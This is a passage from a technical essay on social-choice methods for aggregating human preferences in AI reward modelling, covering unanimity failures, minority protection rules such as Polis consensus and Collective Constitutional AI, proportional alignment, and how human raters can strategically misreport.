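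The objection is less damaging in reward modelling than in a theory of rational choice, because a developer needs only a procedure. Randomising is also less risky for a chatbot than for a couple buying one house, since over thousands of answers an even mixture gives each rater about half of what they want. The practical problem is that prompts can no longer be treated separately. If California, Atlanta and Boston were answers to different prompts, the best answer to one would depend on how well the policy serves each rater on all the others. A reward model that scores one prompt and response at a time cannot represent that dependence.

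### Overruling everyone

So far, each response has had its own separate score. Real reward models compute scores from a response's features, so they can score one response above another even when everyone prefers the other.

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves this for rewards that are weighted sums of fixed features. The example below uses the same idea. Two thirds of the raters value a response by adding its two features, and the other third want the first feature to be as low as possible. Each rater compares every pair of responses and always picks the one they value more.

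| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Value to the majority | Value to the minority | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 0.87 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.54 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | −0.01 | 0.011 | 0.001 | 0.01 | −0.001 |

Every rater prefers D to C, but the fitted reward ranks C above D. The two groups disagree about every other pair, and the items in those pairs differ much more in their features, so those pairs largely determine the two weights, 0.33 and 0.21. C and D are so similar that ranking them correctly hardly improves the fit.

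With a free score for each response, ordinary training would have ranked D above C, since D has the higher Borda score. Averaging separately fitted rewards ranks the pair correctly even with the restricted features, because the mean is higher for D if every rater's reward is. This favours averaging rewards, provided that each rater's own reward is accurate. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, give a case in which a cap on the size of the weights makes the fit reverse a single rater's preference. They think disagreement has a similar effect to a cap, because the loss penalises large rewards when some raters will contradict them.

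A more flexible reward model doesn't remove the problem in general. Hollender and Kraiczy construct failures for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree, and for neural networks with bounded parameters and one hidden layer of any fixed width greater than one. The polynomial construction needs more responses as the degree rises, so raising the degree can avoid any particular counterexample, but no fixed degree avoids them all. Majority labels don't solve the problem either. Ge and colleagues prove that with linear rewards, any rule based only on which response the majority prefers must sometimes contradict a unanimous preference.

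Hollender and Kraiczy show that, for linear rewards, ordinary training respects unanimity if the differences between compared responses all have the same length and point equally often in every direction. The guarantee fails when the lengths vary. Real datasets are far from this uniform, but a developer could bring them closer by rescaling the differences or collecting comparisons in neglected directions.

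Ge and colleagues instead use a rule that fills the ranking from the top. It tries responses in order of how many majority contests they win, and accepts one only if some linear reward can place it in that position without contradicting a preference that all raters share. This assumes that a linear reward can describe each rater's ranking. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, drop that assumption by adding a small correction to each response's reward. They choose weights that keep the corrections small and reverse few pairs. A new response has no correction, so only the linear part is useful after training.

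They tested that linear part on data from the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator for group discussions. In this data, groups of five people ranked four statements.

| | Unanimous preferences reversed | Other majority preferences reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary linear Bradley–Terry fit | 2.24% | 22.71% |
| Nasipuri and colleagues' method | 0.44% | 1.72% |

These reversals were counted on the same comparisons used to fit the methods. They show that linear rewards could have matched the data much better, but not that the new method ranks unseen responses well. Part of the difference in the right-hand column arises because the Bradley–Terry fit isn't designed to follow majorities. The 2.24% is harder to justify, although five people agree unanimously much more often than a large pool of raters would. Hollender and Kraiczy consider the problem most relevant when the "raters" are a few written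 principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. In that case, a reward that favours a less helpful and more harmful answer is plainly wrong.

### Near-duplicate responses

Language models often give the same answer in slightly different words. Suppose the dataset for the cycle example also contains C′, a paraphrase of C that every rater likes exactly as much as C. Each Borda score below comes from comparing a response with the others in the dataset.

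| | A | B | C | C′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda score without C′ | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | – |
| Borda score with C′ | 0.455 | 0.545 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Mean reward, with or without C′ | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The fitted reward now ranks B first and A last, with a gap of about 0.27, although nobody's opinion of them has changed. This happens because B usually beats C, A usually loses to C, and C now counts twice. Averaging rewards fitted separately to each rater keeps A and B tied, because a Bradley–Terry rater's reward for A or B doesn't depend on what else is in the dataset.

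*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) shows that the standard fit is not robust to near-duplicates, but a weighted version is. Each response's weight is the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other response in the dataset. C and C′ would each get about half of C's former weight, which restores the tie. In an experiment with neural networks, near-duplicates also changed the standard fit much more than the weighted one. The method relies on a measure of distance between responses, and a poor measure may place two answers close together even though they differ by the word "not".

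Adding an exact copy of an option doesn't change the probabilities that a maximal lottery gives the other options. In this example, C and C′ would share the one-third probability that C had alone. Halpern and colleagues point out that a near-copy can change the lottery, however similar it is to the original.

### Richer representations

Whether a reward model detects a preference cycle depends on which responses it can distinguish. Dong and colleagues take the model's loss above the lowest that any predictor could achieve and split it into two parts. Embedding loss comes from treating different responses as the same, and agreement cost comes from forcing the preferences between responses the model can distinguish into a single score.

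Their example is a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 2/3. If the model can't distinguish A from C, it has to give them equal rewards. B beats one of them and loses to the other, so the cycle averages out to an even contest. The extra loss is 0.057 for each pair of different responses, and all of it is embedding loss. If the model can distinguish all three, the embedding loss disappears and the cycle no longer averages out. The best single reward still scores all three equally, so the extra loss is again 0.057 per pair, but all of it is now agreement cost.

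Dong and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated data and in people's preferences about jokes and sushi. As the representation became more detailed, embedding loss fell and agreement cost rose. The total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail, which they take as evidence that a representation can be too detailed.

That conclusion is stronger than the mathematics supports. If a richer representation keeps every distinction that a simpler one makes, it can reproduce any reward built on the simpler one, so the best achievable loss can't rise. Any increase must come from imperfect fitting or from representations that lose earlier distinctions. Extra detail does stop helping once the remaining error is a cycle. After that, a developer can predict raters' choices more accurately only by modelling pairs of responses instead of scoring each response separately.

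## Which rules protect minority views?

A reward can be perfectly coherent and still leave a fifth of the raters with nothing they want. Whether a rule protects them depends on what protection means, and people use the word for at least three different things:

- A veto stops the system from giving answers that a minority finds intolerable.
- Proportional weight gives a minority influence in line with its numbers, so 20% of raters decide about 20% of the answers.
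- A floor makes the worst-off group as well off as possible.

These aims can conflict. Suppose 90 raters value only answer A, 10 value only answer B, and each side finds the other's answer intolerable. A veto rules out both answers, so the system refuses. Under proportional weight, the system answers B 10% of the time. Under a floor, it answers B half the time, because any other split gives one side its preferred answer less than half the time.

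| Rule | Veto | Proportional weight | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging ratings | No | No | No |
| Averaging probabilities | No | Only if the developer mixes raters' policies | No |
| Geometric pooling | For anyone close enough to certainty | No | No |
| Nash product | For anyone left at or below their fallback | In simple cases, if applied to whole policies | Only the fallback itself |
| Minimum | For whoever would end up worst off | No | Yes |

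The Nash product comes closest to covering all three. If a share w of raters value only A, the rest value only B, and the policy answers A with probability p, the logarithm of the product is proportional to

w × log p + (1 − w) × log(1 − p)

which is highest at p = w, as in the earlier example with 60 raters against 40. The minimum of p and 1 − p is highest at one half whatever w is, so the minimum rule ignores numbers altogether. A single careless rater can also set the minimum for everyone. MaxMin-RLHF, which trains a model for the worst-off group, reduces that risk by working with groups instead of individuals.

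### Intensity and numbers

Whether geometric pooling protects a minority view depends on which raters feel strongly. In the comparison example, it produces the result preferred by the fifth rater over the one preferred by the other four, but that changes when different raters feel strongly. The table gives each rater's probability of preferring A, followed by the pooled probability.

| Four raters, each | Fifth rater | Averaging probabilities | Geometric pooling |
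|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.01 | 0.522 | 0.396 |
| 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.590 | 0.592 |
| 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.862 | 0.972 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.794 | 0.940 |

When four raters strongly prefer one response and a fifth mildly prefers the other, geometric pooling gives the fifth rater's choice a probability of 0.03, while averaging gives it 0.14. Geometric pooling also gives that choice a lower probability than averaging when the two sides hold equally strong opposing preferences, at 0.99 and 0.01.

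A minority with share w wins under geometric pooling only if its average log-odds are more than (1 − w)/w times as strong as the majority's. A minority of one rater in five needs log-odds more than four times as strong, and a minority of one in a hundred needs them more than 99 times as strong.

With geometric pooling, one extreme rater in the majority can reverse a result that would favour the minority under averaging. Suppose two raters prefer A with probability 0.20, two are almost indifferent at 0.51, and one is at 0.9999. Averaging gives A 0.484, so the option preferred by the two dissenters wins. Geometric pooling gives A 0.786, almost entirely because of the one extreme rater.

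Counting each rater's vote equally ignores how much each person has at stake. Four raters may slightly prefer an answer with a joke that the fifth finds humiliating, which is a reason to count intensity. But the log-odds would look the same if the fifth rater just strongly disliked the answer's punctuation, and raters can exaggerate.

### When the scale hides intensity

Rating forms often lose information about how strongly raters feel before any rule can use it. In the rating example, the fifth rater gives A a 1. Suppose 1 was the lowest mark on the form, and the rater would have given −10 if allowed. A's mean would then have been 2.8, and B would have won with 4.8. Because the form stops at 1, A's mean is 5.0 and A wins.

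The cap also weakens the Nash product. With a fallback of zero, a score of −10 rules A out, while a score of 1 only lowers its product. The fifth rater still wins against five mild opponents who score A at 6 and B at 4, because the products are 7,776 for A and 8,192 for B. Against six, the products are 46,656 and 32,768, and A wins. If the form allows a 0 and the rater uses it, A's product is zero and no number of opponents can outvote that rater, an effect few raters would expect from lowering a score by one point.

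Still, a cap protects mild raters from intense ones, because no rater can count for more than the full width of the scale.

### Multiplying over groups

A developer can average judgments within each group and then multiply the group averages. This gives a group of 100 people as much influence as a group of 900.

The best-known rule of this kind comes from Polis, an open-source platform where participants vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements that other participants have written. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, describe how the software sorts participants into opinion groups by their votes and then scores each statement. For group g and statement s,

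P(g, s) = (1 + number in g who agree) / (2 + number in g who voted)

The score, called group-informed or group-aware consensus, is the product over all k groups:

C(s) = P(1, s) × P(2, s) × … × P(k, s)

The added 1 and 2 smooth the estimate, so a group with no votes counts as 0.5 and a group with three votes, all in favour, counts as 0.8. A pass also counts as a vote, so it lowers the score as much as a disagreement does.

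| | Group 1 (900 people) | Group 2 (100 people) | Overall agreement | Consensus score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement X | 95% agree | 20% agree | 87.5% | 0.20 |
| Statement Y | 70% agree | 70% agree | 70% | 0.49 |

X has more supporters, but Y scores more than twice as high. This effect is intended. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains that even one small group, if united, can keep a statement from scoring highly. This protection depends on weighting the groups equally. If each group's agreement rate were instead raised to the power of its population share, 0.9 or 0.1, X would lead by 0.81 to 0.70.

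Unlike geometric pooling of individual raters, this rule doesn't account for how strongly raters object. Someone who finds X abhorrent casts the same vote as someone who mildly dislikes it. The rule protects dissenters only if enough of them end up in the same group.

### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project used this score to choose principles for a language model. They trained it by constitutional AI, in which a grader model picks whichever of two responses better fits a written principle. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) reports that 1,002 US adults, a sample representative by age, gender, income and region, contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators cut the list to 275 statements, and the Polis method found two opinion groups.

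The statements scored 0.64 on average, ranging from 0.04 to 0.96. The team took the highest-scoring ones until it had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's existing constitution. This put the cutoff at 0.723, which is about the score a statement gets when 85% of each of two groups agree with it. A statement with unanimous support in one group still needed about 72% in the other, so 28% of the smaller group could block it by disagreeing or passing. If the existing constitution had contained more ideas, the cutoff would have been lower.

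Anthropic's 2023 account, *Collective Constitutional AI*, gives examples of statements the groups blocked. One put the common good above individual preferences and rights, and another put personal responsibility and liberty above collective welfare. The public constitution contains neither, so it gives the model no guidance on that dispute. Most statements were much less divisive, and simply counting supporters would probably have selected many of the same ones.

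### Who counts as a group?

The Computational Democracy Project itself warns that the score can vary significantly with the choice of groups. In the example above, if the software had grouped 300 people from the larger group with the 100 objectors, 76% of the new group of 400 would agree with X. X's score would rise from 0.20 to 0.72, well above Y's, even though nobody had changed a vote.

Several steps in Polis affect how it groups participants. The software drops participants with fewer than seven votes and fills in missing votes with each statement's average. It then places each participant on a two-dimensional map based on their votes, tries dividing the map into two to five clusters, and keeps the number that separates people best. A minority whose disagreement doesn't show up in those two dimensions has no group of its own. In the Anthropic experiment, participants cast an average of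 34 votes each on 275 statements, so the standard method would fill in most of the votes with averages.

In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) examined 119 Polis conversations with at least 100 participants each. Of the 114 with a recorded number of groups, 85 had two. Polis updates its clusters from the previous ones as votes arrive, so the result can depend on how the conversation unfolded. When Gelauff clustered the final votes afresh, the number of groups stayed the same in only 70 of 112 conversations, rose in 33 and fell in 9. A minority with a veto under one count might not have it under the other, though Gelauff doesn't argue that the new counts are more correct.

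Polis also influences which statements people see. Gelauff calculates that if ten people all agree with one statement and ten all disagree with another that is otherwise alike, the first gets 121 times the priority of the second. A minority's proposal can therefore drop out of view before many of its potential supporters have seen it. Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, notes that there has been almost no research on which algorithms such platforms should use, although their claim to include everyone depends on that choice.

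Opinion groups may not match the social groups people usually mean when they talk about protecting minorities. Huang and colleagues could not balance their sample by race because the survey company's tools didn't track it. Demographic groups can also contain sharp disagreement, even among people who share every recorded trait.

Some rules protect minority views without dividing people into fixed groups. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (2025) applies one such rule, *justified representation*, to online comments. If ten comments are chosen for 1,000 people, the rule guarantees that in any group of 100 who all approve of the same comment, at least one person approves of something on the list. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) found that methods of this kind represented participants better than methods that look for consensus,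 which can miss minority views. These methods suit a list of comments for people to read, but a constitution chosen this way might include both of the blocked statements about liberty and the common good, and the model would have to follow two contradictory principles.

### Giving each view its share

If a system answers the same question many times, it can divide its answers among the views that raters hold. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, call this population-proportional alignment and define it by

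π(y) ≥ α × w(y)

Here π(y) is the probability that the policy gives answer y, w(y) is the share of raters whose favourite is y, and α is a number between 0 and 1. At α = 1, the policy gives each favourite with a probability equal to the share of raters who prefer it.

Pairwise comparisons limit how many raters can share a favourite answer, even though they don't reveal what each rater's favourite is. If A beats B in 45% of comparisons, at most 45% of raters can have A as their favourite, because all of those raters would have chosen it over B. The method therefore finds each answer's lowest win rate against any rival, u(y), and outputs each answer with probability proportional to u(y). If a fraction w of raters favour an answer, its probability is at least w divided by the sum of u(y) over all answers.

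Suppose 45% of raters rank three answers in the order A, B, C, 35% rank them B, C, A, and 20% rank them C, B, A.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters whose favourite it is | 45% | 35% | 20% |
| Lowest win rate, u | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Proportional method | 37.5% | 45.8% | 16.7% |
| Ordinary training or Nash learning, no KL penalty | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The u values add up to 1.2, so each favourite gets at least 83% of its share. B gets more than its share because it wins most comparisons.

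Full proportionality isn't possible from comparisons alone. If half the raters rank the answers A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A, every comparison splits evenly and B is nobody's favourite. If half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B, every comparison still splits evenly, but B is the favourite of half the raters. The method gives each answer one third in both populations, so every favourite gets two thirds of its proportional share. Kim and colleagues prove that with M possible answers, no method that uses only comparisons can guarantee every answer more than 2/M of its proportional share, which is very little when a language model can give so many answers. They also prove that no rule can both guarantee a positive share and always choose an answer that beats every other by majority.

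The method assumes that each rater has a fixed ranking. When raters choose inconsistently, it splits answers by each one's share of the labels instead of the share of raters who favour it. In the comparison example, it would give A 52% of the time and B 48%, although four of the five raters lean towards A.

In a test on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, the method gave every film at least 49% of its proportional share, while RLHF and Nash learning gave some people's favourites nothing. However, the films it chose won 60% of comparisons with randomly drawn ones, compared with 78% under RLHF. Results with language models were more mixed. When simulated groups preferred different styles, α was 0.50, against 0.38 for DPO, but when they wanted different levels of expertise, it was 0.14 against 0.13.

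In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) instead train several reward functions, each with its own weight and policy. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for any two responses, the total weight of the reward functions that score one higher equals the share of raters who prefer it. A developer can then pick a policy at random by weight, show users several answers, or let them choose a policy. The method needs several raters per comparison but no record of who they are. For an average squared gap of ε between the weights and the raters' shares, the number of reward functions needed grows in proportion to 1/ε, regardless of the number of raters.

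On four datasets, ensembles of two to four reward models often matched the raters' split more closely than any single reward that always favours one response could. This is a weak baseline, because a Bradley–Terry reward can also predict a 60–40 split. The ensemble's advantage is that its policies give different answers. But calibration on pairs doesn't guarantee that everyone's favourite appears among those answers. In the example where every comparison splits evenly, an ensemble with one reward that ranks the responses A, B, C and another that ranks them C, B, A is perfectly calibrated for both populations, although it never ranks B first.

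In *Proportionality in Ranking Compression*, Halpern, Liu and colleagues (2026) study what a small set of equally weighted rankings can preserve when developers know every rater's full ranking. Such a set can always give groups with the same top answers their share of the rankings, rounded down. For example, if 20 out of 100 raters put the same two answers on top, a set of five rankings can include at least one that does the same. A set can also always preserve each answer's share of high positions. But for some populations, no set can meet the same kind of quota for every pair of answers. This doesn't contradict the result on calibrated ensembles, because that result allows unequal weights and a small average error.

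### Objections to a veto

A common complaint about vetoes is that they produce bland answers, because an answer that 75% of every group accepts beats one that some groups love and another rejects. In the Anthropic experiment, the model trained on the public constitution reflected the survey answers of every US political group less well than the model trained on Anthropic's own constitution, by two to three percentage points. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public-constitution model declined to give political opinions more often.

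The same model was more willing to answer controversial questions that evidence can settle. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists think it was real, while the other model refused to answer. Ordinary training has a similar weakness even without a veto. Halpern and colleagues point out in their social choice survey that Borda scores also favour broadly acceptable responses over ones that people love or hate. Blandness may be acceptable when one answer has to serve everybody, but it is harder to justify when users could choose among several policies.

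Vetoes also let a small group block what nearly everyone wants. The harm depends on what happens when nothing passes. Blocking "the AI should refuse to do this" may leave the AI free to do it, so the group that benefits from the default gains most from a veto. A minority can veto a rule it dislikes, but it still needs the majority's consent to pass a rule it needs. A developer can require a minimum group size or weight groups partly by size, though both changes protect the smallest groups less. Proportional methods avoid deadlock, but they allow some answers that a minority finds intolerable.

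The hardest objection to protecting minority views is that some don't deserve it. The fifth rater in the comparison example may reject A because it mocks disabled people or because it shows them respect, and the probability is 0.01 either way. All of these rules treat the two cases the same, so someone has to decide separately which views to protect. In the Anthropic experiment, moderators removed hateful statements before the rest of the process, so they also had a veto.

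Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues instead offer a statistical filter. They prove that a developer can remove reward functions that disagree with the population unusually often without losing too much calibration. The filter has little effect where opinion is deeply divided. In the MultiPref dataset, the average majority is 63%, so the best single reward disagrees with a random rater at least 37% of the time. A reward counts as an outlier under their theorem only if it disagrees at least twice as often, or at least 74% of the time, so a reward that always sided with the minority would not qualify, because it would disagree 63% of the time. Where most raters agree, the filter can remove rewards that reflect minority views, whether or not those views are well founded.

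A view's rarity is a poor test of whether it is wrong. In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, Freedman (2026) imagines that researchers had built AI in 1956 and aligned it with the values of their time. Many views that are now widely held would have been outliers then. Freedman proposes a "jury" of reward models, each fitted to one person, that votes openly on the system's answers and gains new members as values change. In tests with simulated raters from different centuries, both the jury's make-up and the voting rule could change the outcome substantially. Open voting at least lets outsiders see whose objections the system overrode.

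## Which rules resist raters who misreport?

Any rule that gives more weight to stronger preferences also gives raters a reason to exaggerate. A single rater can move a geometric pool almost anywhere, while averaging probabilities limits each of n raters to a shift of 1/n. Majority votes, medians and picking a rater at random can remove the incentive to lie, but they do so by ignoring how strong the preferences are.

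### How far one rater can move the result

Suppose the fifth rater in the comparison example, whose true probability of preferring A is 0.01, reports 0.0001 instead. The table gives the pooled probability of A for this report and two others. The last two columns show geometric pooling after clipping, which raises any report below a floor to that floor and lowers any report above a matching ceiling to that ceiling.

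| Fifth rater's report | Averaging probabilities | Geometric pooling | Clipped at 0.05 | Clipped at 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.590 | 0.592 | 0.592 | 0.592 |
| 0.01 | 0.522 | 0.396 | 0.477 | 0.514 |
| 0.0001 | 0.520 | 0.206 | 0.477 | 0.514 |

Reporting 0.0001 instead of 0.01 barely changes the arithmetic mean, because it lowers the total of 2.61 by less than 0.01. When log-odds are averaged instead, the same lie moves the fifth rater's value from −4.6 to −9.2, doubling their contribution. This rater could then bring the pooled probability down to their own 0.01 by reporting about 9 in a trillion.

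El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2021), in *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median*, call a rule arbitrarily manipulable if one voter can produce any outcome. They note that averaging has this defect when reports are unbounded. Geometric pooling averages log-odds, which are unbounded, so it has the same defect.

Typing in an extreme probability takes a rater no extra effort, but faking one through choices does. If the developer smooths the data by adding one imaginary choice for each response, a rater who picks B m times in a row produces log-odds of −log(m + 1). Reaching −4.6 takes about 100 choices, and reaching −9.2 takes about 10,000.

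### What clipping costs

Clipping each reported probability to between ε and 1 − ε keeps every rater's log-odds between −L and L, where L = log((1 − ε)/ε). One of n raters can then shift the average log-odds by at most 2L/n. At ε = 0.05, L is about 2.94, and reports of 0.01 and 0.0001 both count as 0.05, so a rater gains nothing by reporting the lower number.

The floor also works against sincere raters. It raises the fifth rater's honest 0.01 to 0.05 or 0.10, depending on where the developer sets it. A wins at 0.10, and would win at any floor above 0.08, despite that rater's objection.

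Clipping also leaves mild raters free to exaggerate up to the limit. If the fifth rater's true probability were 0.35, reporting 0.05 would lower the pool from 0.592 to 0.477 and make B win. The other four can do the same. If all five go to their limits, the pooled log-odds become

L × (share of raters preferring A − share preferring B)

and A gets 0.854. The rule has turned into a majority vote.

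### Exaggeration under averaging

Raters can also gain by exaggerating when probabilities are averaged, but here those with mild views gain the most. The fifth rater can lower the average by only 0.002, by reporting 0 instead of 0.01. One of the other four can raise it from 0.522 to 0.592 by reporting 1 instead of 0.65. When the data are choices, exaggerating this way means always picking the response one leans towards. If everyone does it, the average is 0.8, which is again the vote share.

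With three or more responses, raters can also gain by reversing a preference. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) traces this point to Siththaranjan and colleagues, whose Borda result implies that raters can have a reason to misreport under ordinary training. In the earlier example, three raters rank the responses A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A, so the Borda scores are 0.7 for B and 0.6 for A. If two of the first three raters falsely put B last, B's score drops to 0.5 and A wins. If only one of them does so, A and B tie.

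Averaging ratings lets each rater shift an option's score by at most the width of the scale divided by n, the number of raters, but that can still be enough to change which option wins. In the rating example, A leads B by 5.0 to 4.8. If the fifth rater reports 0 for A and 10 for B instead of 1 and 8, B leads by 5.2 to 4.8.

### Gaming the Nash product

Under the Nash product, a rater can change the outcome by changing the ratio between their scores, but not by multiplying them all by the same factor. In the rating example, B wins by 2,048 to 1,296. Rater 1, who prefers A, can halve B's product by rating it 2 instead of 4, and A then wins. A rating of 0 would rule B out. The fifth rater can rule A out in the same way, and if both do so, both products are zero and the rule cannot choose between A and B.

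If the fallback is a refusal that raters score themselves, a rater can also manipulate the result by overstating how much they like refusals. In the earlier example, where raters 1 to 4 rate a refusal 3 and the fifth rates it 0, A wins by 81 to 8. The fifth rater can reduce A's product to zero by claiming that a refusal is worth 1, the same as A. Using a fallback that raters don't score themselves prevents this kind of misreporting but not the first kind.

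### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that the problem is general. Suppose voters can submit any ranking of the options and a rule picks one winner without using chance. If at least three options can win and no voter can ever gain by misreporting, the rule is a dictatorship, meaning that the same voter's favourite always wins. *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences* (2020) counts this among the main results of social choice theory.

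The theorem concerns rankings, but asking for ratings or probabilities doesn't avoid it. Suppose two sets of scores rank the responses in the same order but produce different winners when everyone else's reports are held fixed. A rater holding either set would prefer the same winner, so the rater whose honest scores produce the worse one would gain by submitting the other set. A strategyproof rule that picks one response without chance therefore can't respond to how strongly a rater prefers one response to another, even when there are only two responses. Geometric pooling and the Nash product both fail this requirement, because each can change the winner when only the strength of one rater's preferences changes.

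A developer can still limit the kinds of preferences raters may have, add randomness to the rule, charge raters for their influence, or tolerate small gains from lying.

### The cost of strategyproofness in RLHF

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applies the theorem to reward learning. It first shows that existing methods can be manipulated. In one example, rater 1 values only a response's first feature and rater 2 only its second. Response a has 0.5 of each feature, while b has 0.75 of the first and none of the second. If both raters report honestly, their rewards total 1 for a and 0.75 for b, so a wins. If rater 1 pretends to dislike the second feature as much as they like the first, a's total falls to 0.5 and b wins, which raises rater 1's true reward from 0.5 to 0.75. A similar lie works against MaxMin-RLHF.

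A single liar can also do almost unlimited damage. In their example, which uses a method that maximises average reward, rater 1 claims to care intensely about a feature that matters to nobody. The policy then switches from a response that all the other raters like to one almost worthless to everyone. However, the example lets the liar report a reward as large as all the others' combined. If the developer rescaled every rater's reward to the same size, this lie would fail against two or more honest raters.

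The main negative result is that any strategyproof method can, in the worst case, achieve only 1/k of the best policy's total reward, where k is the number of raters. Suppose each rater has a different favourite, and everyone's second choice is the same response, which they like almost as much. That response has a total reward of nearly k. If one rater dictates the choice, the chosen response has a total of about 1.

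The argument is sound for rules that don't use chance. For rules that do, the proof relies on a version of a theorem by Gibbard that omits some strategyproof rules. One such rule picks a rater at random and tosses a coin between that rater's top two responses. In the example above, it selects the shared second choice half the time and so gets about half the best total. This rule also does badly if each rater has two private favourites ahead of the shared response, so the factor of k may well be correct, but proving it requires a different example.

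### Median rules

Suppose five raters are choosing the length of an answer, and their ideal lengths are 50, 100, 200, 300 and 600 words. Each rater likes a length less the further it is from their ideal on either side. Economists call such preferences single-peaked.

The median is 200 words. If the rater who wants 600 claims to want 5,000, the median stays the same. That rater could move it only by claiming to want fewer than 200, which would make the answer even shorter. The mean is 250 words, and the same rater could raise it to exactly 600 by claiming to want 2,350. The median resists exaggeration because it depends only on which side of it each report falls.

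In 1980, Hervé Moulin showed which voting rules are strategyproof when preferences are single-peaked. *Obvious manipulations of tops-only voting rules* (2022) states his result for rules that treat raters alike, use only their ideal points and can produce any outcome. Such a rule is strategyproof exactly when it takes the median of the n reports together with n − 1 fixed votes that the designer sets in advance. According to *Peak-Robust Voting Rules* (2026), splitting the fixed votes evenly between the two ends of the scale gives the ordinary median, which beats every other outcome in a majority vote.

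A developer can use the fixed votes to make the rule more cautious. With five raters and all four fixed votes at the low end, the rule selects the lowest report. If the line runs from refusing a request to answering it in full, any rater can force a refusal, and none can gain by misreporting. But the developer has to choose one end to favour, so this veto can't protect both sides of a dispute.

In the comparison example, the median probability is 0.65 for any report below that from the fifth rater, so a report of 0.01 has the same effect as one of 0.49. With an odd number of raters, the median exceeds 0.5 exactly when most of them prefer A, so choosing between two responses by the median is the same as taking a majority vote.

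The guarantee requires single-peaked preferences, so someone who likes both very short and very long answers may gain by lying. *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules* (2026) shows that, when the number of raters n is odd, such a rater must still know at least (n + 1)/2 of the other reports to be sure that a lie is safe. With 41 raters, that means 21 of the other 40.

The guarantee also weakens when raters divide probability among several responses. The medians for the separate responses may not sum to one, and rescaling them creates a new opening. *A Social Choice Analysis of Optimism's Retroactive Project Funding* (2025) gives an example with three voters, which works equally well for responses:

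| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1's true view | 0.57 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Rater 2 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| Rater 3 | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Rescaled medians, all honest | 0.506 | 0.276 | 0.218 |
| Rescaled medians if rater 1 reports 0.65, 0.20, 0.15 | 0.557 | 0.253 | 0.190 |

The false report gives rater 1 almost exactly the result they want. It lowers the medians for B and C, so A's share rises after rescaling even though A's own median stays at 0.44. The same analysis lists two rules without this flaw, Independent Markets and Majoritarian Phantom. Both move the fixed votes until the medians sum to one, so no rescaling is needed.

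### The geometric median is not the geometric mean

The geometric median of a set of points, which is easily confused with the geometric mean, is the point with the smallest total distance to them. On a line, it is the ordinary median. For 1, 2 and 9, the geometric median is 2 and the geometric mean is 2.6. If the 9 becomes 900, the geometric median is still 2, but the geometric mean rises to 12.

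El-Mhamdi and colleagues study the geometric median for reports with several dimensions, such as a set of reward weights. No minority of colluding voters can move it arbitrarily far, so it is much safer than an average. But in two or more dimensions it isn't strategyproof. In a simple example, a voter can bring the result about 15% closer to their target by lying, according to the paper's measure, and in contrived cases the gain by that measure has no limit.

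With many voters whose reports come from a smooth distribution, how much a voter can gain by misreporting is limited, and the limit depends on how polarised the voters are. A voter gains by falsely emphasising the dimension on which the others already disagree most. If everyone did this, that dimension alone could decide the vote.

### A median of fitted rewards

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method based on ordinary medians. It fits a separate linear reward to each rater and takes the median weight for each feature. To allow for estimation error, it scores each policy by the least favourable medians consistent with the data, then picks the policy with the highest score.

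A rater's possible gain from lying is at most a constant times

κ × √(d/m)

where d is the number of features, m is the number of comparisons per rater, and κ measures how poorly the rater's comparisons cover the available policies. The bound also contains a small logarithmic term. Four times as many comparisons halve the possible gain. If the developer knew the reported weights exactly, lying would gain nothing.

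The method assumes that the policy can set each feature independently of the others. The best policy then sets each feature to its maximum if the median weight is positive and to its minimum if negative, so raters are in effect voting on each feature separately. Language models can seldom set features independently. For example, an answer can't be both as detailed and as short as possible. When features trade off against each other, a rater may again gain by lying about one feature to influence another.

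The paper also concludes that the policy approaches the highest possible average reward as raters and comparisons increase. Its proof relies on the median weight converging to the mean, which happens when opinion is symmetric but not when it is lopsided. In a large population with the same mix of views as the comparison example, the median reward gap favours A by 0.62 while the mean favours B by 0.42, and adding raters doesn't bring the two together.

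### Paying for honesty

Park and colleagues keep the pooling rule and charge raters for their influence. In their motivating example, one rater gives the first of two answers a probability of 0.6 and all the others give it 0.2. The rule takes each answer's lowest reported probability and rescales, so honest reports give the first answer 1/3. The first rater can raise that to exactly 0.6 by reporting 13/15 instead of 0.6.

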